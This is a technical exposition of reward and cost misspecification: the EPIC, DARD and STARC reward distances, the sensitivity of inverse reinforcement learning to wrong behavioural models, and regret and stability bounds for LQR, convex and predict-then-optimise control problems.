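Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance between reward functions called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to evaluate learned rewards without training a policy on each one. Training takes a lot of computation, and its results can mislead. A policy may behave badly because training failed, even though the reward is fine, or behave well even though the reward is wrong. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

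EPIC first replaces each reward R by a canonical version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are random states and actions, drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The term −R(s, A, S′) contributes +Φ(s), γR(s′, A, S′) contributes −γΦ(s′), and the remaining averages cancel against the last term. The second stage draws transitions at random and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. This removes differences of scale, because multiplying one variable by a positive number doesn't change a correlation. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

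Gleave and colleagues prove that if a designer optimises R̂ when the true reward is R, the regret is at most

16K ‖R‖₂ × EPIC(R, R̂)/(1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K measures how well the random transitions cover the ones that the two optimal policies make. No transition may be more than K times as likely under either policy, at any time, as it is in the random sample. Uniform sampling guarantees this with K equal to the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 32 states and 4 actions, K is 4,096 and 16K is about 65,000. The bound still guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is unlikely to give a useful number for a distance of 0.1.

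EPIC doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics, and its regret bound holds in any environment that the sample covers well enough. However, it evaluates rewards on transitions that may never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions because they lie outside its training data. The paper proposes DARD, which draws next states from the actual dynamics. According to Skalse and colleagues, DARD has no regret bound, and impossible transitions can still affect it.

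### STARC

STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC) also uses the actual dynamics, and it removes differences due to redistributing reward over next states, as well as those due to shaping and scale. As an example of how it works, suppose a cleaning robot has two docks, A and B. At each time step it can stay at its current dock or move to the other, and the discount factor is γ = 0.5.

| Cost function | Stay at A | Move A to B | Stay at B | Move B to A | Largest difference from true cost | STARC distance |
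|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True cost with shaping (Φ = 100 at B) | 0 | 51 | −48 | −99 | 100 | 0 |
| Staying at B wrongly free | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |

1. Canonicalise. Fix any policy, here one that stays or moves at random, and compute its total cost from each dock. Under the true cost this is 1.5 from A and 2.5 from B. Then replace the cost of each action by the amount it adds to that total if the robot takes the action once and behaves randomly afterwards. Staying at A gives 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.75. The four canonical costs, in the order of the table, are −0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and −0.75. The shaped cost gives exactly the same four numbers. The third cost gives −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.
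2. Normalise. Divide each list by its length as a vector, which removes scale. The true cost becomes −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, and the third list already has length 1.
3. Measure. Take half the ordinary distance between the two vectors, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. For the third cost it is about 0.71, which means the two vectors are at right angles.

The distances match the regret that each cost causes. The shaped cost causes none, despite its large negative values at B. Under the third cost, a robot that starts at B stays there forever and incurs a true cost of 4, when moving to A would have cost 1.

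This is only one member of the STARC family. Skalse and colleagues allow any linear canonicalisation that removes exactly the shaping and redistribution terms, any norm in the second step, and in the third any distance that is equivalent to a norm up to constant factors. For every member they prove an upper and a lower bound on regret. Call the attainable range the difference between the highest and lowest total true cost of any policy. If ĉ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

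J(π₂; c) − J(π₁; c) ≤ U × (attainable range) × d(c, ĉ).

Conversely, for any two costs there is a pair of policies, ranked in this way by ĉ, for which the loss is at least L × (attainable range) × d(c, ĉ). The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the distance, but are the same for all costs. Any other distance with both properties therefore agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

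The proof of the upper bound standardises both costs and then uses the three-bracket argument from the start of this section. Geometry helps to explain why there is also a lower bound. A policy's occupancy measure records the discounted frequency of each transition, and the policy's total cost is the sum of each frequency times that transition's cost. The attainable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each cost function ranks its points along some direction. Shaping and redistribution change only the part of the direction that doesn't affect the ranking within the polytope. STARC in effect measures the angle between the two directions after that part is removed. If the angle is large, the two costs must rank some pair of points differently, and the true costs of those points must differ substantially.

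STARC uses the attainable range, which avoids the difficulty with the three-state loop, where a loss of 2 looked small beside a reward of 100. EPIC's bound instead uses ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC therefore has no upper bound of the STARC kind. It has no lower bound either, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies alike. Redistribution alone can push the EPIC distance close to 1, because a reward plus a large redistribution term is almost perfectly opposed to the same reward minus that term.

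This is partly a difference of purpose. Redistribution is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same, so a designer who expects them to change has reason to want a distance that is sensitive to redistribution. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and the reward depends only on the states, every policy earns the same return and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards.

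STARC's lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, so a large distance doesn't imply that the optimal policy for ĉ is a bad one. In the earlier example, three actions have true costs 0, 1 and 100 and specified costs 0, 100 and 1. The STARC distance between the two cost functions, calculated as for the robot, is about 0.86, but an exact optimiser still chooses the right action because its cost is 0 under both.

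Skalse and colleagues computed how closely 223 candidate distances correlated with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for the STARC distance closest to them in form, and 0.87 for a version that adds up absolute differences instead of squares. The choice of norm greatly affected the correlation for some of the other distances, and one change of norms reduced it to 0.05 for an EPIC variant.

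A test on a simulated robot arm was less encouraging. The arm's states are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance by sampling. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The order is as expected, and Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values. Such an estimate is good enough to choose between two learned rewards but gives little information about the regret of either.

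Calculating any of these distances also requires the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for benchmarks whose true reward is hard to query. The benchmark's creators can query it once to build a proxy within a known distance of it, then compare all later rewards with the proxy. By the triangle inequality, a reward's distance to the truth is at most its distance to the proxy plus the proxy's own error. Without access to the true reward, one can still check whether rewards learned by different methods agree, although methods that share a wrong assumption may agree on a wrong reward.

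### Rewards learned from a demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour using a behavioural model, an assumption about how the person's actions depend on what they want, such as perfect optimality or Boltzmann-rationality. Any such model is wrong to some extent. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate use STARC to measure how far the inferred reward can then be from the true one. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate call a model ε-robust to a given departure from it if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one.

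For the Boltzmann model, and for a similar one in which people maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, a departure from the model is tolerable if and only if the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their actual one. Errors of any size in the precision β or in the weight on the entropy bonus meet this condition. The results for these two errors come from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers. In all but the smallest problems, the model of perfect optimality isn't robust to anything once ε is small enough, because even perfect data can't rule out rewards with different rankings.

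An error in the discount factor is much more harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed γ differs at all from the person's own, none of the three models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. An example shows why. Ann and Bob can each reach a destination directly, at a cost of 1, or by a two-step detour. Both steps are free for Ann. For Bob, the first costs 900 and the second costs −1,000. Both discount with γ = 0.9, so the detour's discounted cost is 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 for Bob, the same as for Ann. Bob's cost function is Ann's with shaping added, and the two behave identically.

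Suppose a learning algorithm assumes γ = 0.89. At that discount factor, Ann's cost still favours the detour by 1. Bob's detour costs 900 − 890 = 10, so his cost favours the direct route by 9. The two costs rank the routes in opposite orders and are at distance 1. But Ann and Bob supply the same data, so the algorithm infers the same cost for both. By the triangle inequality, that inferred cost is at least 0.5 away from either Ann's cost or Bob's.

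Errors in the assumed dynamics have the same effect through redistribution. In the earlier heater example, a redistribution averaged to zero if the room warmed half the time, but added 2 per use if it warmed 60% of the time. Suppose two people both value switching on the heater at 1, and the second person's reward is the first's minus that redistribution. An algorithm that wrongly assumes 60% then puts the second person's value at 1 − 2 = −1. Again, the two people behave the same way, but their rewards are opposed under the assumed dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens with any error in the transition probabilities.

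A third result is that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is ε-robust, for any ε below 1, to small differences between the observed policy and the one the model predicts. Take a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values one action 0.02 above another. They choose it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 choices, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance can easily reverse the inferred preference. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because adding shaping can make any reward large.

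If the person is nearly indifferent, getting their preference backwards does them little harm in absolute terms, and the distance is large only because STARC divides by the attainable range. The loss can be serious if they care a great deal but choose clumsily, and we can't tell from the data which case applies.

The results on γ and the dynamics are also worst-case results. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, shaping of size x shifts the comparison between the two routes by 0.01x, so x must exceed 100 to overturn an advantage of 1. This example would not apply to an algorithm that could rule out people like Bob. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the designer must then be sure that the restricted set contains the true reward. There is some evidence that typical errors are less harmful than the worst case.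 *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a less wrong one led to smaller errors.

Better behavioural models are hard to obtain, however. Published estimates of people's discount factors vary widely, and behavioural research suggests that people don't discount exponentially. Learning the behavioural model from the same data as the reward doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that selecting for simple explanations always leaves degenerate solutions available. This matters when the designer intends to optimise the inferred reward as a statement of what the person wants, but not much when the goal is only to copy the demonstrator in the same setting, where a wrong reward that produces the right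 behaviour is enough.

### Stable decision problems

In these examples two errors combine: a difference in cost that would be harmless by itself and a small mistake about the world. Statisticians had studied such combinations much earlier. In *Stable Decision Problems* (1978), Joseph Kadane and David Chuang considered someone who must choose a decision d without knowing a quantity θ. A loss function L(θ, d) and a probability distribution for θ, which they call an opinion, define the problem. Neither is ever exactly right. Roughly, they call the problem stable if a decision that is nearly optimal for one close approximation to it is nearly optimal for every other close approximation as well. (This is unrelated to the stability of a closed loop.)

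For Kadane and Chuang, two loss functions are close if they differ by at most a small ε for all θ and d. With the opinion held fixed, the three-bracket argument then limits the regret to 2ε, so an error in the loss can't cause instability by itself, but an error in the opinion can. Suppose the loss is the squared error (θ − d)² and the statistician, certain that θ = 0, chooses d = 0. In fact, θ is n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The mean of θ is then 1, so d = 1 is the best choice. For n = 100, choosing 0 has an expected loss of 100 and choosing 1 an expected loss of 99. As n grows, the opinion becomes more accurate in the sense that the probability of θ not being 0 goes to zero, but the regret stays at 1. If the rare value is n² instead of n, the regret grows without limit. Kadane and Chuang prove that squared error is unstable for every opinion when θ can be any real number. A bounded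 loss is stable for every opinion, provided that it varies continuously with θ at a rate that doesn't depend on the decision.

The loss function can cause the same trouble when its error is small in most cases but not in all. Suppose a homeowner can buy insurance for 0.5 or go without. The specified loss of going without is always 0, so a homeowner who minimizes it doesn't buy insurance. The true loss of going without is also 0, except in an event with probability 1/n, where it is n. As n increases, the probability that the specified loss is wrong approaches 0. But the expected true loss of going without is still 1, so the regret is 0.5 for every n.

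The cost in LQR is a squared error, which is unbounded, so there is no uniform bound ε on how wrong the cost can be. A guarantee for LQR therefore has to come from the structure of the linear problem.

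## Small errors in smooth, quadratic and linear problems

The worst cases for the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound were choices between separate options, where a tiny error could switch the decision from a good option to a clearly worse one. Many control decisions, such as how much power to give a heater, vary continuously instead. The cost curve is almost flat near the best setting, so a slightly wrong setting adds little cost, and this added cost shrinks faster than the error does.

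### The curvature bound

Let F(d) be the true total cost of a decision d, which may be one number or a list of numbers, and let F̂(d) be its specified cost. Suppose F has curvature at least μ, meaning that for any two decisions d and y

F(y) ≥ F(d) + ∇F(d)·(y − d) + (μ/2)|y − d|².

The designer picks the d̂ that minimises F̂, so ∇F̂(d̂) = 0. If the gradients of the two costs differ by at most δ at that point, the true gradient ∇F(d̂) has size at most δ. Now put d = d̂ in the inequality and ask how small the right-hand side can get as y varies. Its minimum is F(d̂) − |∇F(d̂)|²/(2μ), so no decision has a true cost below F(d̂) − δ²/(2μ). Therefore

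regret ≤ δ²/(2μ).

Halving the gradient error cuts the bound to a quarter. The decision d̂ also lies within δ/μ of the best decision, by a lemma that Mania and colleagues use.

Suppose d can be anything from −1 to 1, the true cost is d² and the specified cost is (d − 0.1)². The difference between the two costs varies over a range of 0.4, so the bound on regret from the last section is 0.4. The curvature is 2 and the gradient error is 0.2, which gives 0.2²/4 = 0.01, equal to the actual regret.

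The gradients must be close, and close costs don't ensure this. Suppose the specified cost equals d² except in a narrow dip at d = 0.1, where it is 0.011 too low. The bottom of the dip is slightly below zero, so the optimiser chooses d = 0.1 and loses about 0.01, nearly as much as the largest error in the cost. The curvature bound still holds, but δ is 0.2 because the true cost has a slope of 0.2 at that point and the specified cost has a slope of zero. Fitting a cost to data and checking only its values can leave dips like this.

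### Three steps through the Riccati equation

In LQR the decision is the gain K. With several states the average cost isn't a convex function of K, so the curvature bound doesn't apply to it directly. But there is an exact formula for the cost of a wrong gain, which Mania and colleagues take from earlier work by Fazel and colleagues:

J(K) − J(K\*) = trace[ Σ(K) (K − K\*)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (K − K\*) ].

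Here Q and R are the true weights, P and K\* are the corresponding Riccati solution and gain, and Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state under the gain K. This formula is the average-cost version of the sum that follows from Zanon and Bemporad's algebra.

Suppose the specified weights are Q + ΔQ and R + ΔR, with neither error larger than ε.

1. The Riccati solution moves by order ε. Write L = A − BK\* for the closed-loop matrix. To first order, the change in P is the sum of (Lᵀ)ᵗ(ΔQ + K\*ᵀ ΔR K\*)Lᵗ over all steps t. This is the extra cost that the old controller would incur because of the errors. Switching to the new optimal controller changes the total only to second order, since the old controller was already at a minimum. The powers of L shrink geometrically in a stable closed loop, so the sum is finite.
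2. The gain moves by order ε. In each state x, the optimal input minimises uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu), which is a quadratic function of u, and the weight R ensures that it has some curvature. Errors of order ε in R and P change its gradient by order ε, so by the lemma above its minimiser moves by order ε.
3. The true cost rises by order ε², because K − K\* appears twice in the exact formula.

In the heated room example, the temperature follows x⁺ = x + u + w, where x⁺ is the next value of x and the noise w has variance 1 (slightly more than in the table of thermostats at the start). The true weights are Q = R = 1. Raising the specified R to 1.1 moves P from 1.618 to 1.662 and K from 0.618 to 0.602. The first-order formula gives a change in P of 0.045, and the actual change is 0.044. The true average cost rises by only 0.0008, or 0.05%.

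### Flat near the truth, unbounded far from it

The same calculation works for errors of any size.

| Specified R (true value 1) | Gain K | Variance of x | True average cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 1.618 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.602 | 1.19 | 1.619 | 0.05% |
| 1.2 | 0.587 | 1.21 | 1.621 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.667 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.333 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 24% |
| 110 | 0.091 | 5.76 | 5.81 | 259% |

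Doubling the error from 10% to 20% nearly quadruples the loss, as the ε² rule predicts. Even an engineer who overstates the price of energy by a factor of two loses only 3%. This may partly explain why setting Q and R by intuition works as well as it does.

The rule fails for large errors because Σ(K) also depends on the gain. Between R = 2 and R = 110, the squared gain error (K − K\*)² grows about twentyfold, from 0.014 to 0.28, while the temperature variance grows more than fourfold. The gain error can't grow much further, since K can't fall below zero, but the variance has no upper limit. For a very large specified R, the gain is about 1/√R and the true cost about √R/2, so R = 10,000 gives a cost of about 50.

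Errors in the other direction are much safer here. As the specified R falls towards zero, the gain rises towards 1, the value at which the thermostat corrects the whole deviation in one step. The true cost rises only to 2.0, so an engineer who treats energy as free loses no more than one who overstates its price sixfold. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so understating Q is as dangerous as overstating R. If the state weight is exactly zero, the closed loop may not be stable.

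These calculations assume that the true cost is quadratic and that the controller's cost differs from it only in the weights. They don't cover the occupants who mind cold more than heat, because no choice of Q and R can express that preference.

### Bounds for general systems

The first-order formula doesn't determine how small ε has to be, but a bound in *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization* (Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair, 2024) does, for errors in A, B, Q and R together. The proof writes the change in P as the fixed point of a map and shows that the map is a contraction (it brings any two matrices closer together) on a ball whose radius is proportional to ε, so the fixed point must lie in that ball.

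The theorem's constant contains the factor τ²/(1 − ρ²), where τ and ρ are numbers with ρ below 1 such that the size of Lᵗ never exceeds τρᵗ. If deviations die out slowly, ρ must be close to 1 and the factor is large, so the closed loop is more sensitive to errors in the cost. The largest error ε that the theorem covers also shrinks, in proportion to (1 − ρ²)⁴/τ⁴. In the room one can take τ = 1 and ρ = 1 − K. Moving from the thermostat with K = 0.618 to the one with K = 0.091 raises τ²/(1 − ρ²) from 1.2 to 5.8 and cuts (1 − ρ²)⁴/τ⁴ almost 600-fold.

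Mania and colleagues had already allowed for an error in the state weight. They needed this for problems with partial measurements, y = Cx plus noise, and a cost on y instead of x. The state weight is then CᵀQC, so an error in the sensor matrix C can make it wrong even when Q is correct.

Jadbabaie and colleagues require Q to be positive definite, so that every deviation adds to the cost. This excludes some ordinary problems, such as one where the state also includes the temperature of an unheated cellar, which drifts back to its usual value by itself and has no effect on the room. If the cellar's temperature doesn't matter, its weight in Q is zero. Newton, Balzano and Seiler (2026), in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations*, cover this case because they assume only detectability, which permits a zero weight on any motion that dies out without control.

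Their proof compares the optimal costs of the two problems by applying the first problem's controller to both, which avoids the fixed-point argument. On the second problem, that controller costs at least as much as the optimal one, so P can rise by at most the difference between the controller's costs on the two problems. Reversing the roles of the two problems limits how much P can fall.

The measure of stability in this bound is the largest value of ‖(zI − L)⁻¹‖ over all complex z with |z| ≥ 1, which describes how strongly the closed loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. For the thermostats in the table, this value equals 1/K and rises from 1.6 in the first row to 11 in the last. The leading part of the constant grows with the square of this value, so the bound becomes more than 40 times worse.

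Newton and colleagues keep R the same in both problems, though they expect the analysis to extend to errors in R. They measure the error in a square-root factor of Q, a matrix C with Q = CᵀC (unrelated to the sensor matrix above). This matters where the true weight is zero, as for the cellar, because giving it a weight of 0.0001 then counts as an error of 0.01, the square root of that weight. Their theorem bounds the error in P, and a lemma extends the bound to the gain. Combined with the exact formula, this again gives a regret of order ε², once ε is small enough for the closed loop to stay stable.

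A designer can compute most of these constants without knowing the true cost. In Newton and colleagues' bound, they depend on only one of the two problems, which can be the specified one. The designer still has to assume a limit on the error, and the bound then limits how far the true P can be from the computed one. Newton and colleagues prove that a small enough range of ε exists but give no formula for it.

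### One cost or several

Jadbabaie and colleagues developed their bound for an engineer who has several quadratic objectives but hasn't decided how to weight them. The engineer solves an LQR problem for each weighting in a grid and offers the resulting controllers as options. They prove that for any optimal trade-off, one of these controllers achieves nearly the same value on every objective. If the weightings differ by ε, the value of each objective differs by at most a constant times ε.

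This rate is weaker than ε² because the theorem bounds the change in each objective separately rather than in their weighted sum. A controller K that is optimal for the weighted sum is usually not optimal for any single objective, so each objective still has a nonzero slope at K. The change in a single objective therefore has one term proportional to the change in K and another proportional to the square of that change. The first term vanishes only if the original K is optimal for that objective.

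Take the room again and split its true cost into comfort (the average of x²) and energy (the average of u²).

| Specified R | Comfort | Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1708 | 0.4472 | 1.6180 |
| 1.1 | 1.1885 | 0.4303 | 1.6189 |
| Change | +0.0177 | −0.0169 | +0.0008 |

The two parts change by about 0.017 each, in opposite directions, so their sum barely changes. If the occupants care only about the sum, the 10% error in R is negligible. If they also have a fixed energy budget or a limit on discomfort, the relevant change is about twenty times larger. The ε² result therefore limits the change in the sum but not the change in each part.

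The constants in the theorem on menus are also very large. Consider two objectives for the room, x² + u² and x² + 2u². Every quantity that enters the constant is then at most 3, but the constant contains 3²⁹, or about 7 × 10¹³, and the theorem covers only errors below roughly 3⁻¹⁷. Even at the largest error it covers, the theorem guarantees accuracy only to within about 500,000, leaving aside unspecified constant factors. Yet switching from the best controller for one objective to the best for the other raises the first objective only from 1.618 to 1.667. Jadbabaie and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are unlikely to be tight. The theorem is useful for showing how fast the error vanishes and what makes it worse, but an engineer who wants a number would do better to solve the Riccati equation for several plausible weights.

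### Linear objectives

If the cost is a linear function of the decision and the feasible decisions form a polytope, one of the polytope's corners is optimal. That corner stays optimal until the error in the cost is large enough to make another corner look better.

Suppose a driver can choose route A, which takes 10 minutes, or route B, which takes 12. If the specified time for A is 11.9 minutes, the driver still chooses A and loses nothing. If it is 12.1 minutes, the driver chooses B and loses 2 minutes. The regret jumps from zero to 2 minutes when the error passes 2 minutes, and stays there however much larger the error becomes.

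Finite Markov decision processes behave in the same way, because a policy's total cost is linear in its occupancy measure. In the three-state loop of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, the specified reward at the instrumental goal can rise from the true value of −1 to about 0.99 before staying there becomes more attractive than the round trip, so an error of up to about 1.99 is harmless. With a slightly larger error, the agent stays there forever and loses 1.97 per step. Testing the agent with a somewhat smaller error would not reveal this loss.

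This affects how to judge a specified cost that comes from a prediction. In the predict-then-optimise setting, a program predicts the costs from available data, such as the weather and the time of day, and then optimises as if the predictions were correct. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, argue that the program should be trained to reduce regret instead of prediction error. If two options take 10 and 12 minutes, predictions of 15 and 17 are both off by 5 minutes but still lead the program to choose the faster option, while predictions of 11.5 and 11 are off by at most 1.5 minutes and lead it to choose the slower one.

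Regret is hard to train on because it is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so a learning algorithm can't use its slope to improve. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex function called SPO+ that is never below the regret. In the example, if the prediction for route A is e minutes too high and the one for B is correct, SPO+ is zero up to e = 1 and then rises by 2 per minute. It reaches 2 at e = 2, where the regret jumps to 2. SPO+ therefore penalises predictions that come close to reversing the choice, even before they cause any loss. Under some conditions, including that costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean, minimising SPO+ with unlimited data gives the same decisions as minimising regret. In simulated shortest-path problems, SPO+ outperformed ordinary least squares mainly when the prediction model fitted poorly.

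The method needs examples in which the true costs, such as travel times, eventually became known. If nobody can measure the true cost, the designer can't train on regret.

Later work shows that the jumps matter less on average. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, study how often the best two decisions are nearly tied. Suppose route A's time advantage over route B varies from day to day, uniformly between −10 and 10 minutes, and the specified cost always overstates A's travel time by e minutes. The driver chooses wrongly only when A is faster by less than e, which happens with probability e/20, and then loses e/2 minutes on average. The expected loss is e²/40, or 0.1 minutes a day for an error of 2 minutes. So the average loss over many different linear problems can also be of order ε², provided that few of them are close to a tie.

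Hu and colleagues conclude that, when the model can represent the true average costs, fitting it in the ordinary way and then optimising can reduce regret faster than training on decisions directly. This is consistent with the simulations of Elmachtoub and Grigas, where the advantage of SPO+ came from models that could not represent those costs. The averaging doesn't help when the same problem recurs, as in the three-state loop.

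The loss also depends on the shape of the feasible set. If the set is a disc instead of a polygon, a small change in the cost vector's direction moves the best decision only a small distance along the edge. For a disc of radius 1 and a cost vector of length 1, a directional error of 0.1 radians raises the cost by only about 0.005. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) accordingly obtains much stronger guarantees for SPO+ when the feasible set has a curved boundary.

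### Convex costs with limits and kinks

Real control problems often combine curved costs with kinks or hard limits. A heater has a maximum power, and a penalty on |u| has a kink at zero that keeps the heater off when using it would help only a little. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2021), in *Reinforcement learning for linear-convex models with jumps*, study linear systems with costs and limits of this kind over a finite time, with random disturbances that may include sudden shocks. They assume that the cost is convex and has curvature at least λ in the input.

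They prove that the optimal policy is Lipschitz in the state, so the input changes by at most a constant times the change in the state. An error in the dynamics then changes the policy and the resulting performance at most in proportion to the error. Both of their problems have the same cost functions, so these theorems don't cover cost misspecification. But in proving them, they show that the total cost has curvature at least λ as a function of the whole input process, which is the condition required for the curvature bound.

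Suppose the specified and true costs share the same limits and kinks, and differ only in a smooth part whose slopes are wrong by at most ε. An input at one time affects all later states, so the gradient error δ of the total cost is at most Cε, where C depends on the dynamics and the length of the run. The earlier argument still works with limits and kinks, because they are the same in both costs and cancel when one compares the gradients. The optimal inputs then differ by at most Cε/λ, measured over the whole run, and

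regret ≤ C²ε²/(2λ).

The constant C can grow exponentially with the length of the run if the system is unstable without control, so the result is most useful for short runs or stable systems.

When the cost has both a kink and curvature, small errors can be harmless, and the loss from larger ones grows continuously from zero. Suppose the true cost of using the heater at power u is u²/2 + |u| − 0.5u, where the last term is the benefit of the heat. The best choice is to leave it off. If the designer overstates the benefit as anything up to 1 per unit, the heater stays off and nothing is lost. At 1.2 per unit, it runs at a power of 0.2 and the loss is 0.12, within the bound of 0.7²/2 ≈ 0.25.

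## Whether a controller optimal for the wrong cost is still stable

A controller that minimises a badly wrong cost can still be guaranteed to bring the system to rest, because the stability proof uses only the specified cost. The regret bounds so far all required a limit on how far the specified cost is from the true one.

### The value function as an energy

Suppose there is no noise and no discounting, and the specified cost ĉ is zero at the target and never negative. Let V be the value function for ĉ, and let x⁺ be the state that follows x under the policy optimal for ĉ.

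1. Some policy reaches the target at a finite total cost, so V(x) is finite.
2. Under the optimal policy the Bellman equation reads V(x) = ĉ(x, u) + V(x⁺). So V(x⁺) − V(x) = −ĉ(x, u), and V falls at each step by exactly the specified cost of that step.
3. V can't fall below zero. The specified costs of the whole run therefore add up to at most V(x₀), and ĉ must tend to zero.
4. If ĉ is positive away from the target, say at least q|x|² for some positive q, then x must tend to the target as well.

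Control engineers call a function that decreases like this a Lyapunov function. In the heated room, V(x) = 1.618x². When the temperature is one degree from the target, V is 1.618. One step later, the deviation is 0.382 degrees and V is 0.236. V has fallen by 1.382, which is the cost of the step, 1 for the temperature and 0.382 for the heater.

The true cost c appears in none of the four steps. The same is true for nonlinear systems. Lin and colleagues require only that the running cost be at least α₁|x|² + α₂|u|² for some positive α₁ and α₂ (besides smoothness). Even their allowance for errors in the model depends only on the specified cost. If the model's error is at most c₁|x| + c₂|u|, the loop stays stable when

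c₁L + c₂²L²/(4α₂) < α₁,

where L limits how steeply the value function can rise. For the continuous-time room ẋ = u with cost x² + u², this allows an error of up to 0.5|x|. The controller in fact tolerates anything below 1.0|x|.

Step 4 requires more than necessary. The unheated cellar from the last section has zero weight in the cost, so the specified cost ĉ can be zero while the cellar is still cold. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues, 2022) handles such states by adding a second function W to V. The change in W over each step must be at most ĉ − w, where w is positive whenever the state is away from the target. V falls by ĉ, so V + W falls by at least w. If the cellar's deviation z shrinks by 10% a step, W = z² works, because it falls by 0.19z² each time. The existence of such a W is a form of detectability, which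 means roughly that no part of the state can stay away from its target indefinitely without affecting the cost.

### What LQR guarantees for any positive weights

Bertsekas (2017) states the classical theorem for linear systems in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*. Suppose that R is positive definite, Q = CᵀC, some linear controller stabilises the system, and x tends to zero whenever u and Cx both do (detectability). Then the Riccati equation has exactly one positive semidefinite solution, which gives the value function, and the resulting controller is stable.

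For the cart on a frictionless track, a cost that weights position but not velocity satisfies detectability, because the cart can't keep moving without its position changing. The optimal controller is therefore stable. If the cost weights velocity but not position, detectability fails, and the optimal controller brakes the cart and leaves it wherever it stops.

The system x⁺ = 2x + u runs away when left alone. If the cost puts weight 1 on u² and weight q on x², the optimal gain K lies between 1.5 and 2 for every positive q, so each step at least halves the deviation. When the true weights are both 1 and the system starts from x = 1, the lowest attainable true cost is 4.24, and a gain of 2, the limit as q grows, gives a cost of 5. Using the wrong positive q raises the true cost by at most 18%. In the heated room, by contrast, overstating the price of energy could raise the true cost without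 limit, because a deviation there persists instead of growing, which lets a controller that treats energy as expensive correct it very slowly.

The theorem comes with a safety margin. In continuous time, suppose the actuator delivers n times the intended input u = −Kx. Differentiating V = xᵀPx and using the Riccati equation gives

dV/dt = −xᵀQx − (2n − 1)uᵀRu,

which is negative for every n of at least ½. The gain can therefore halve or rise without limit, and the loop stays stable. Half is also the exact limit in some cases. For ẋ = x + u with a tiny state weight, the gain is just above 2, half of it is just above 1, and any gain below 1 fails to stabilise.

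The loop also tolerates some lag in the actuator. Suppose the actuator multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω by a complex number μ, and let ℓ = K(iωI − A)⁻¹B be the loop's own factor at that frequency. The loop can lose stability only if 1 + μℓ = 0 at some frequency. But Kalman's return-difference condition is |1 + ℓ| ≥ 1, and substituting ℓ = −1/μ gives |μ − 1| ≥ |μ|, which is false whenever the real part of μ exceeds ½. A pure phase shift of φ degrees has real part cos φ, so the loop stays stable for every shift below 60°. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) state the result for any Q and R with positive eigenvalues, provided the cost has no cross terms between state and input, so the weights need not describe anyone's preferences.

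The phase margin is not guaranteed without the condition on cross terms. For example, a cart controller with gains of 1 on position and 0.1 on velocity is stable, so by the theorem of Zanon and Bemporad it is optimal for some positive-definite cost with cross terms, but its phase margin is only 6°.

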